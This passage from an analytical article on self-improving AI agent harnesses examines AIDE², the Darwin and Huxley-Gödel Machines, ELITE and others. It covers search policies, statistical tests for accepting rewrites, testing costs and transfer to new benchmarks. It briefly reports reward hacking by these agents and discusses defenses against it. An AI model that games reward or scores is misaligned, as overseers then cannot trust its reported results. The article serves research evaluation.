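Suppose there are only two strategies. The conservative one averages 0.60 after 15 tries, and the aggressive one averages 0.50 after 5. Their values are 0.60 + 0.63 = 1.23 and 0.50 + 1.09 = 1.59, so the rule picks the aggressive strategy despite its lower average. Its bonus shrinks with each try, so if its average stays at 0.50, the rule returns to the conservative strategy once the aggressive one has had 12 tries.

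In 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ instead draws the strategy at random, with better odds for strategies whose best solution has a higher score. The textbook rule uses the average score. The best score is arguably more relevant here because the agent submits only one program, so a strategy that usually fails but occasionally produces something excellent can be more useful than a reliable one.

AIDE₈₅ also forks its best solution every five steps, taking the best program so far and asking for an improvement under a different strategy. If a conservative approach produced the leading program but small changes no longer help, the agent can try an aggressive rewrite of that program while keeping the original. A new draft in the aggressive style would throw away everything the agent has achieved. In Noqta's account of the July post, the agent forks when progress stalls. The September paper describes a fixed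 interval of five steps, so the agent forks even when its current strategy is still making progress, though it spends only a fifth of its steps this way.

On the task where AIDE₀ had put nearly everything into one draft, AIDE₈₅ kept using several strategies. The outer loop had replaced the agent's greedy search with a more varied one. The outer loop's own rule for choosing between agents, which was among the parts that no rewrite could change, remained greedy.

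### How AIDE₈₅ saves on text

AIDE₀ puts the code and output of every earlier program into each prompt for a draft or an improvement. The prompt therefore grows with every step, and providers charge for the text that a model reads. If each program adds one unit of text, the prompt at step n contains n − 1 units, and the total over N steps is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2

This comes to 4,950 units for 100 steps and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the steps takes about four times as much text. An agent whose prompts stay at five units would need 500 and 1,000. If text were the only expense, quadrupling the budget would give AIDE₀ about twice as many steps and the agent with constant-size prompts four times as many.

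AIDE₈₅ keeps its prompts at a roughly constant size. When it asks for a draft or an improvement, it includes a short summary of the starting point and recent programs and leaves out the rest of the history. Srikanth and colleagues rebuilt the prompts from runs on four held-out benchmarks and compared AIDE₈₅'s with AIDE₀'s at the same point in a run. By the end, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were typically 7 times smaller on machine-learning competitions, over 40 times smaller on a weather-forecasting task, and about 50 times smaller on algorithm contests and on FML-Bench. Noqta gives a single figure from July, 16-fold, but the reduction evidently depends on the type of task and the length of the run.

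Weco's engineers had already made part of this saving in AIDE_human, whose prompts were smaller than AIDE₀'s by a factor of 3 to 14 at the end of a run. The agents from the main run had smaller prompts still, by a further factor of 2.6 to 5.7 on three of the benchmarks and 13 to 14 on weather forecasting.

Shorter prompts also prevent a type of crash. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and AIDE₀ crashes when its history no longer fits. This ended five of its runs on FML-Bench and 48 of its larger-budget runs on algorithm contests. AIDE₈₅ had no such crashes.

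An agent that sees only a short summary of its history may repeat its mistakes, so AIDE₈₅ also keeps a small memory of errors. If at least 15% of the programs in a run have failed, the agent collects the last lines of recent error messages, removes duplicates, and adds up to three of the recurring ones to its prompts. An out-of-memory error, for instance, can help the model avoid loading all the data at once. When failures are rarer, the agent omits the messages to save space. The loop set the 15% threshold itself.

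### Safeguards, useful and otherwise

AIDE₈₅ has several additions meant to make its results more reliable. Every request for code now includes a reminder that the final score comes from hidden data and that the model should prefer approaches likely to work there. If the model returns fewer than 40 characters of code, too short for a real solution, the agent asks again. Another addition is the patch to one task's scoring script. On a separate set of tasks, AIDE₈₅ did less reward hacking than AIDE₀, but nobody has shown which of the changes was responsible.

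One safeguard had no effect at all. To avoid submitting a program with a lucky high score, AIDE₈₅ finds the median score of its top programs and penalizes each program for its distance from that median. This sounds sensible, but it can't change which program wins. Suppose the top three programs score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78, and the penalty is half the distance from the median of 0.80. The adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.77, so the order is the same. In general, a score s above the median m becomes

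s − c(s − m) = (1 − c)s + cm

where c is the size of the penalty as a fraction of the distance. As long as c is below 1, a higher s still gives a higher result. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and confirmed that it never changed the agent's choice. In July, Noqta had listed "statistical outlier removal" as one of three defenses against reward hacking that the loop had built.

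The useless penalty survived because the loop scores whole agents. A rewrite that contains one good change and one pointless change can still beat the incumbent, and all later versions inherit both. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are complex and that they can't say which components produce the gains. The shorter prompts measurably affect cost, and the new search policy visibly spreads the agent's attempts, but it is unknown how much each contributed to the rise from 0.703 to 0.778. To find out, Weco would have to remove the components one at a time and retest the agent.

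### Ideas that the loop rejected

Most of the rejected proposals concerned the search policy or how the agent selects among its solutions, and fewer dealt with prompts and reliability. Many of the rejected proposals resemble well-known methods from computer science, some decades old. The table gives examples from the three runs, with each grade relative to the incumbent at the time.

| Proposal | How it works | Change in grade |
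|---|---|---|
| Islands | Separate populations of solutions develop side by side and occasionally exchange or combine members | −0.021 |
| Tournaments | A language model compares solutions in pairs to select the better ones | −0.090 |
| Restart decisions | The agent decides whether to keep refining a solution or start again | −0.078 |
| Response to stagnation | The agent explores more when its score stops rising | −0.040 |
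| Majority votes | Several results are combined by vote before submission | −0.031 (best of three variants) |
| Variance-based exploration | The agent explores more where results vary more | −0.080 |
| Credit from descendants | The results of later solutions affect the rating of the solutions they came from | −0.004 |
| Near-tie rules | The agent may prefer the runner-up when the top scores are close | −0.007 (best of at least five variants) |

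Noqta takes the rejections as evidence that the loop was doing real science, since it tried fashionable methods and dropped those that performed worse. This is reasonable for some of the proposals, such as tournaments, which lowered the grade by 0.090, more than the entire gain of the main run. But differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs of the same agent, so the loop had no real evidence against credit from descendants, which Noqta lists as underperforming. The loop rejected that proposal because a candidate has to score higher than the incumbent, and this one happened to score slightly lower.

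The rejected proposal gave solutions credit from their descendants, much like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade ranking, but it did so within the inner loop, among solutions for a single task. Its grade is therefore weak evidence of whether the outer loop would benefit from judging agents by their descendants.

A large drop in the grade doesn't prove that an idea is bad, either. Each proposal is one implementation of an idea, added to one agent, and Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature could score very differently. For example, variance-based exploration lowered the grade by 0.080, even though it is closely related to the UCB1 rule that AIDE₈₅ uses. The method may be unsuited to these tasks, or the code may have been poor.

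The loop's own analyses repeatedly give a clearer reason for the failure of ensembles, which combine the results of several model calls. The extra calls used money that could have paid for more search steps. That reason depends on the budget and the price of the model. With a larger budget, further search steps will at some point add little, and the money might then be better spent on an ensemble.

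## Is a kept change a real improvement? Noise, lucky scores and the cost of testing

AIDE²'s outer loop keeps a rewrite if its grade is higher than the incumbent's. The new version may have earned that grade by being better, but it may also have been lucky, spent more, or gained from changes that suit only the selection benchmark. A rewrite is a real improvement if it has a higher expected score at the same cost. The expected score J(a) is the average that agent a would reach over endless runs on all tasks of the intended kind. Nobody can measure it exactly. With spending held equal, the loop sees only the grade

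g(a) = J(a) + f(a) + e(a)

where f(a) is the advantage from suiting the particular tasks in the selection benchmark, and e(a) is luck. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and in a search through hundreds of programs, one early difference can change everything that follows. A rule that keeps the highest g rewards luck and a good fit as much as ability.

### How luck can look like progress

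Suppose that none of 99 rewrites changes J, and that each grade has a random error with an assumed standard deviation of 0.01. The errors average zero, but the loop keeps the rewrite with the highest grade. The largest of 99 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so that rewrite will look about 0.025 better than it is. The overestimate is about 0.015 with 10 rewrites and about 0.032 with 1,000.

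The loop would also seem to improve step by step. If all versions are equally good, the k-th one graded has a 1/k chance of getting the highest grade so far. With a starting agent and 99 rewrites, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

A chart of the run would show the grade climbing about four times although nothing had improved.

AIDE²'s main run accepted seven rewrites, and the two repeats accepted two and four, so the counts alone are weak evidence of progress. The timing is more convincing, because luck alone would produce most new records early and only about 1.3 at step 28 or later, while the main run had five. Luck alone would lift the grade by 0.075 only if the error were about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues call differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so an error of 0.01 or somewhat more is plausible. At 0.01, luck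 would explain no more than about a third of the rise on average.

A false acceptance affects the rest of the run, because every later rewrite starts from the new incumbent's code and has to beat its grade. Suppose the incumbent's grade is 0.015 too high and a rewrite makes a real gain of 0.01. The rewrite will pass only if its own grade is also lucky, which happens about 31% of the time, compared with 84% if the incumbent's grade were accurate. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can derail the search. An archive limits the damage because new versions can branch from other versions, but one with a lucky score is still chosen for rewriting more often than it should be.

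An inflated grade for the incumbent also makes AIDE²'s narrow rejections even weaker evidence, since a version that scored 0.004 lower may have been slightly better. Hidden scores kept AIDE² from accepting rewrites that had beaten the incumbent only on the public score, which made up about a quarter of its graded rejections. But hidden scores have random errors too, so they don't solve this problem.

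*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT) reports a rewrite that outscored the starting agent during the search but not in a larger test. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the highest-scoring rewrite solved 19. The researchers then ran both agents three times on the full benchmark of 89 tasks, where the starting agent averaged 26.0 and the rewrite 25.0. The rewrite's main new feature, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

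### Statistical tests for accepting a rewrite

The obvious remedy is to grade each version more times. AIDE²'s accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average. With the assumed error of 0.01, Weco would have to grade the candidate and the incumbent about 11 times each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size while accepting only 5% of worthless rewrites. Since grading already costs much more than writing the rewrites, a run would cost roughly ten times as much.

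A test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear can save some of that money. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build such a test into a self-improvement loop (SGM). It takes the place of the proof that Schmidhuber's machine required. The test resembles a series of bets that the candidate is better. It starts with one unit of money. Both versions attempt the same task, X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, and λ is the fraction of the money at stake. After n tasks the money has grown or shrunk to

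E_n = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λX_n)

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are not profitable on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The loop therefore accepts the candidate once E_n reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. With λ = 0.5, a task that only the candidate solves multiplies the money by 1.5, a task that only the incumbent solves halves it, and a task that both solve or both fail leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but with one loss the candidate needs ten wins.

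A 5% risk per test adds up over a long run. If a loop tested 40 worthless rewrites, it would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one. SGM therefore spreads a total risk δ over all its tests, for instance by giving the k-th test

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These shares add up to δ, so the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most δ. But they also make later tests very strict. With δ = 0.05, the money must reach 40 in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth.

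Wu and colleagues tried this on a small numerical problem where they knew the true value of every setting. A simple loop that accepted any setting that looked better on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM made none and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simple loop, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% limit on each test did just as well as SGM with slightly fewer evaluations. When they demanded more accurate solutions, even the simple loop made no mistakes, and SGM used three times as many evaluations for no benefit.

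Cautious testing also rejects some real improvements. In a separate simulation with up to 512 comparisons per test, SGM's tenth test had less than a 5% chance of accepting a real gain of 0.10. The first accepted rewrites in a run may be easy to confirm because they are large, while later ones become nearly impossible to confirm because they are smaller and the test is stricter. In a short run with an image classifier, SGM accepted the first change, which improved accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 on fresh draws from a separate set. It rejected the next change, which gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 on the fresh draws.

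*PACE* (2026) uses a similar betting test but controls the risk of each decision separately. In its experiments, one form of correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) aim for a compromise in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their test, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that do serious harm. This is less strict than limiting the chance of accepting even one such update, and each acceptance allows later testing to be more lenient.

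Gao and colleagues compared the rules on an agent that rewrote parts of its harness for 30 rounds. They used three benchmarks of reading and programming tasks and two language models, with five runs for each combination. The loop used 200 examples to choose updates, and the final test used 300 others. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

| Rule | Gain in test score (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
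|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score is higher | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM (the less strict of two versions) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

Nearly half of the updates that the simple rule accepted were not improvements, yet it finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST. It also accepted far more of the useful updates than TRUST did, and most of its mistakes must have been small or temporary. The statistical tests made the runs steadier. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the simple rule and 0.05 under TRUST. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than this result, because with the experiment's settings it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more.

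None of this removes f(a), the advantage from suiting the selection tasks. Gao and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to use one set of tasks for suggesting rewrites and another for choosing among them. A loop can then reject any rewrite that does worse on the second set. This catches changes tailored to the failures the agent has just studied. But a worthless rewrite still has about an even chance of passing a single noisy comparison, and after many rounds the surviving versions will be partly adapted to the second set too.

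### Judging a rewrite by reading it

Another way to lower the cost is to have a language model predict which rewrites are worth testing. In SIFT, a judge reads the full code of two versions and picks the better one. Each comparison costs about $0.04, and a new version goes through at most ten of them. Testing one version on 50 programming exercises costs about $6. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version i a strength θ_i and assumes that

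P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

The program estimates each version's strength from all the comparisons together, so a win over a strong version counts for more than a win over a weak one. It then combines the resulting ranking with the test scores to decide which versions to rewrite and which to test next.

On Terminal-Bench, the judge's favorite solved 18 of the 50 search tasks, one fewer than the apparent winner. On the full benchmark of 89 tasks, the favorite averaged 32.7 and the apparent winner 25.0. The judge had seen from the apparent winner's code that its new checking routine "likely does nothing on default runs". Across 20 versions from that run, the judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the full benchmark score.

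This is good evidence that reading code can reveal differences in quality that are lost in a noisy score, though it comes from a single search. The judge was also a stronger model than the one running the agents, so some of the skill came from outside the system being improved. A judge may also have a consistent bias, perhaps toward tidy code, that averaging over more comparisons would not remove.

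### Changing the agent without benchmark scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that edits its own code without using task scores. In each generation, the agent reads its code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one into a separate copy of itself. A script discards the copies that don't run or that lack a required part. The model then compares the remaining copies, decides which changes fit together, and reimplements those changes in a single successor. The successor replaces the parent if it passes a stricter check, which includes a short trial of its tools and main program. No version attempts a benchmark task until the search is over.

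Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) three times each, with the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, to guide their searches.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
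|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished one or two tasks behind the others, which is well within the noise. It did better on the other two benchmarks. The DGM and the HGM gained over 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere, as one would expect if much of their gain was f(a). A variant of ELITE that tested the seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one, instead of combining them, showed a similar pattern. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, though Ren and colleagues ran it only once.

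The search was "evaluation-free", but Ren and colleagues know that the final agent is better because they ran the benchmarks afterwards. These benchmark scores are in one respect better evidence than a selection score. The loop didn't choose the final agent for its performance on those tasks, so luck is as likely to have lowered the scores as to have raised them.

During the search, however, the loop can't detect whether it is making progress. In the run that Ren and colleagues analyzed, two of the five accepted successors scored lower than their parents. The first successor had already raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added three more solved tasks. When they removed the checks for working code, the final score averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's.

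The approach depends on most of the proposals being good. In the first generation that produced an accepted successor, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3% and the other scored 3.3%, so nearly any choice would have helped. AIDE²'s loop accepted only seven of 99 proposals, and a loop that took such proposals on trust could easily make its agent worse. ELITE's starting agent came from the DGM and had obvious gaps to fill. But Ren and colleagues also tried the method on an established agent, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5, and its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. That was a single run, but it suggests that the method can do more than fill obvious gaps.

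*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses a different source of evidence, the agent's own experience of editing itself. Each version looks for difficulties in the records of earlier editing sessions, which include the reasoning, commands, errors and code changes. It then edits a copy of itself, which becomes the next editor. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations and can read each other's latest records. In one run, an agent had trouble with long records and added a text search tool that limits its output. The other line copied the tool in the next generation. Agents later used such tools on 9% to 24% of benchmark tasks, depending on the model, so a problem met during self-editing can also matter in ordinary work.

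Yang and colleagues tested the final agent of each line on three benchmarks with two families of models. The two agents' average score beat the starting agent's in all six cases. The largest individual gain was on Terminal-Bench, from 43.8% to 55.1%, but the other line reached only 44.9%, so the average gain was 6.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified with the same models, one agent solved three more of the 120 tasks than the starting agent, and the other solved no more than the starting agent. Averaging both lines is the fairer measure, because picking the better one after the test would reintroduce the selection effect. Yang and colleagues also avoided tuning their prompts on benchmark results. But they ran only one full search with each model family, and they acknowledge that more study is needed to establish how consistently the gains arise.

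The two searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. Loops that chose rewrites by their scores on ten tasks produced agents of similar quality and cost between $7.53 and $12.35. With only ten tasks, one lucky success moves the score by ten points, so the searches were compared with a weak form of testing.

### When testing costs more than the work

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much agents spend on improving themselves while they also have work to do. The agents solved a stream of tasks in a fixed order and could learn only from those they had finished. The total cost in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, is

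N_total = N_task + N_RSI

where N_task covers the tasks themselves and N_RSI, the "tax", covers all attempts at improvement, including those that the agent discards. The study compared six methods on 105 software tasks and 89 terminal tasks, using two models. Three of the methods test their changes before adopting them. Two of these, Meta-Harness and RRSI, rewrite the harness, and EvoSkill writes reusable skills.

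For these three methods, testing made up 74.8% to 93.6% of the tax, which is the amount used for improvement and excludes the tasks themselves. The tax was always larger than the amount used for the tasks, by a factor of up to 3.9. In one case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old skills and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

Zhang, Li and Wang designed a baseline that does no testing. After every four tasks, the model reads its recent failures and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it sees during later tasks. The baseline used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average than the three methods that test, and it was at least as accurate in all four combinations of model and benchmark. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, it solved 78.7% with 215 million tokens, while Meta-Harness solved 77.5% with 763 million. An agent that never learned solved 69.7% with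 186 million.

The study is a strong argument against frequent testing on short streams of tasks, but a weaker one against testing in general. The methods checked their changes on only two to four recent tasks at a time, so they used many tokens to get very noisy evidence. The streams were also too short for later savings to offset heavy token use. Not counting the tokens used for improvement, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per terminal task than the agent with notes. If it had stopped improving and kept that advantage, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to make up for the 578 million tokens it had used for improvement.

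None of the six methods is plain repeated sampling, in which the original agent simply attempts each task several times. The study therefore doesn't show how self-improvement compares with that alternative, but its accounting shows how to make the comparison fair. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and a reliable check can pick out a correct solution, k independent attempts succeed with probability

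1 − (1 − p)^k

The first DGM agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks. With four attempts at each task, it could solve up to 59%, more than the final agent's 50%. The true figure would be lower, because some tasks are too hard for the agent however often it tries, and because ordinary work has no perfect check to pick out a correct attempt. At the DGM's testing cost of nearly $6 per task, the three extra attempts would add about $17.50 per task. The $22,000 search would therefore pay for itself only after about 1,250 tasks, even if the final agent cost no more to run than the first.

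The agent the DGM produced may well have cost more to run than the starting agent, since it wrote several fixes and chose among them, which is repeated sampling inside the harness. The DGM limited each agent's time but not its spending, so part of the gain may have come from extra computation. AIDE²'s dollar limit per task rules this out when comparing versions, but the limit doesn't cover the eight-day search. A full comparison would give the starting agent the same total budget, including the cost of the search, to spend on more attempts.

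## Do the gains carry over to other tasks and models?

An expensive search is easier to justify if the agent it produces also does better outside the conditions of that search. The gains can carry over to hidden data from the same task, to new tasks, or to a different model running in the same harness.

AIDE²'s private scores are already based on hidden data. AIDE₈₅ did well on them, but the loop selected it for those scores. Results on new tasks and with other models are better evidence of whether the gains carry over, and they are more mixed.

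### AIDE² on four new benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues ran four agents on benchmarks that had no influence on the search. These were the starting agent AIDE₀, AIDE₄₇ from about halfway through the run, the final agent AIDE₈₅, and AIDE_human, the production agent that Weco's engineers built.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Runs per task | Main limit per run | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
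| ALE-Bench | Writes heuristics for programming contests | 10 | 10 | $5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| MLE-Bench | Trains models for data-science competitions | 22 | 3 | $5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| FML-Bench | Improves machine-learning research code | 18 | 3 | 100 steps | GPT-5.4 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improves a physics-based weather model | 1 | 3 | $15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench contain new tasks of the same kinds as those in the selection benchmark. Weather forecasting was an unfamiliar subject. In that task, the agent edits the core of a forecasting model and is scored on how much the edited model improves on the original's forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead.

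The next table gives the average scores, each with one standard error. Higher is better throughout.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (improvement, %) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
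| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE_human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The standard error measures how much an average typically varies between repeats of the experiment. If two agents' averages have standard errors s₁ and s₂, the difference between them has a standard error of √(s₁² + s₂²). A difference less than about twice that size could easily be luck.

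AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ by 254 ± 34 points on ALE-Bench, 0.044 ± 0.013 on MLE-Bench and 4.9 ± 1.4 on FML-Bench, so the loop found changes that help on tasks it had never used. AIDE₈₅'s shorter prompts can't have given it extra attempts on FML-Bench, which limited the number of steps, so at least that gain has another source, probably the new search policy. AIDE₀'s crashes, which ended five of its 54 runs on FML-Bench, may account for a little of the gain there.

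Most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. The two rewrites that the loop accepted after AIDE₄₇ added 77 ± 28 points on ALE-Bench and made no clear difference elsewhere, though each had raised the grade on the selection benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues expect some such unevenness, because the grade averages over several types of task and can rise without all of them improving.

### Did the loop match two years of human work?

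The held-out scores for AIDE² support a narrower claim than press accounts often make. These accounts describe it as an agent that spent eight days rewriting another agent and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"; 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes it this way but makes clear that the claim is Weco's.

AIDE₈₅'s clearest win over AIDE_human is on ALE-Bench, where it led by 279 ± 36 points. But AIDE_human, the production agent, had two years of engineering behind it and still scored only 1511 there, while AIDE₀, the stripped-down program the loop started from, scored 1536. Beating AIDE_human on ALE-Bench was therefore no harder than beating AIDE₀.

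The engineers' work did measurably improve results on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, where AIDE_human beat AIDE₀ by 0.030 ± 0.009 and 4.6 ± 1.3. The loop's AIDE₈₅ roughly matched AIDE_human on both benchmarks, leading by 0.014 ± 0.013 on MLE-Bench (about one standard error) and by 0.3 ± 1.5 on FML-Bench. However, AIDE_human itself wrote the loop's rewrites.

In weather forecasting, AIDE₈₅ scored 0.793 and AIDE_human scored 0.404, but this large gap comes from one task with three runs per agent. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all six of their runs. AIDE_human and AIDE₀ each found something comparable in at most one run. AIDE_human's average and error are consistent with one run scoring about 0.79 and two scoring about 0.21.

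If AIDE_human succeeded once and AIDE₈₅ three times, chance would produce a split that favorable to AIDE₈₅ one time in five. Across all four agents, the evolved ones succeeded in six of six runs and the others in two of six, a split that chance would produce 3% of the time. The evolved agents probably find this solution more reliably. Their prompts were much shorter than AIDE_human's, so they may simply have been able to make more attempts. A single task can't show whether they are better at unfamiliar scientific problems in general.

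Srikanth and colleagues' results are consistent across benchmarks. AIDE₈₅'s average was higher than AIDE_human's on all four, which would happen only about one time in 16 if the two agents were equally good. Every evolved run also found the same weather solution. This is good evidence that the loop did more than adapt its agent to the selection benchmark. It is weaker evidence about what two years of engineering are worth, because the engineers were also building a product for customers.

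### Coding agents on new benchmarks

How well a coding agent's gains carry over seems to depend on the benchmark used in the search. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolved on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved only slightly more, 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that the Polyglot agent improved the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, a gain of nine tasks out of 200 that could be luck. A SWE-bench task may require edits to several files in a large project, while a Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file, so a search on SWE-bench may select more strongly for general skills such as finding and editing code.

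The programming language mattered less. An agent that the DGM evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) kept much of its gain on unseen tasks of the same type. Wang and colleagues tested the agent from their long run on SWE-bench Verified on another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. That 5.3-point gain is about two thirds of the 8.2 points it gained on the benchmark used in the search.

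Other tests of the HGM are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues evolved agents on Polyglot and then ran them on parts of two harder benchmarks. The HGM's agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so it gained essentially nothing. The agent from their own Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) reached 26.7% and 55.0%. The search by Liu and colleagues used only 200 tests, compared with 8,000 in the HGM's long run, so luck probably affected the choice of the final agent more. Ren and colleagues also found that the gains of the DGM and the HGM hardly carried over to other benchmarks.

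### The same harness with a different model

Researchers test transfer between models by freezing the evolved harness and replacing the model it calls. If the gain disappears, the evolved changes only compensated for quirks of the original model. The table compares the starting and evolved agents with the original model and with new ones.

| Search | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain (points) |
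|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| DGM on Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| MGM on SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 |
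| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 |

The DGM's SWE-bench agent improved more over the starting harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude model used in the search. The newer model scored no better than the older one in the starting harness, which suggests that the harness's crude tools were holding it back. The Polyglot agent gained only about one point with either Claude model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0% in the starting harness, more than the evolved agent reached with o3-mini, so the Polyglot search probably fixed problems specific to o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot results hardly support this.

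Both DeepSeek models did much worse than Qwen in the starting harness, so the MGM's large gains with them may have come partly from removing an incompatibility, as well as from improving the agent's methods. The HGM's harness from the same experiment showed a similar pattern, reaching 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 70.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Wang and colleagues likewise moved HGM's agent from GPT-5 mini to the larger GPT-5, and it solved 48.8% of the unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks. The best human-designed agent on the leaderboard, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%, or one task fewer. The harness therefore works with GPT-5, but they give no GPT-5 score for the starting agent, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

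For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE₀ against AIDE₈₅ using three models: Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They raised the budget to $20 per run because the OpenAI and Anthropic models are much more expensive. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the better harness, AIDE₈₅, did at least as well as Fable 5 with the basic AIDE₀, scoring 1858 ± 22 against 1796 ± 24. At $5 per run, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ had scored 1790.

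This comparison holds the budget constant, and each step cost more with Fable 5. AIDE₀'s long prompts raised the cost further, and 48 of its 300 runs across the three models stopped early at the context limit. Some of the difference therefore comes from costs and early stops rather than search quality. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the strongest model, Fable 5, scored within one standard error of its AIDE₀ result when run in AIDE₈₅.

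### Do stronger models make harness gains obsolete?

Fable 5's result on MLE-Bench raises the possibility that better models will need less help from a harness. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. But the parts that manage context or divide up the work may still be needed, since any task longer than the context window requires some harness.

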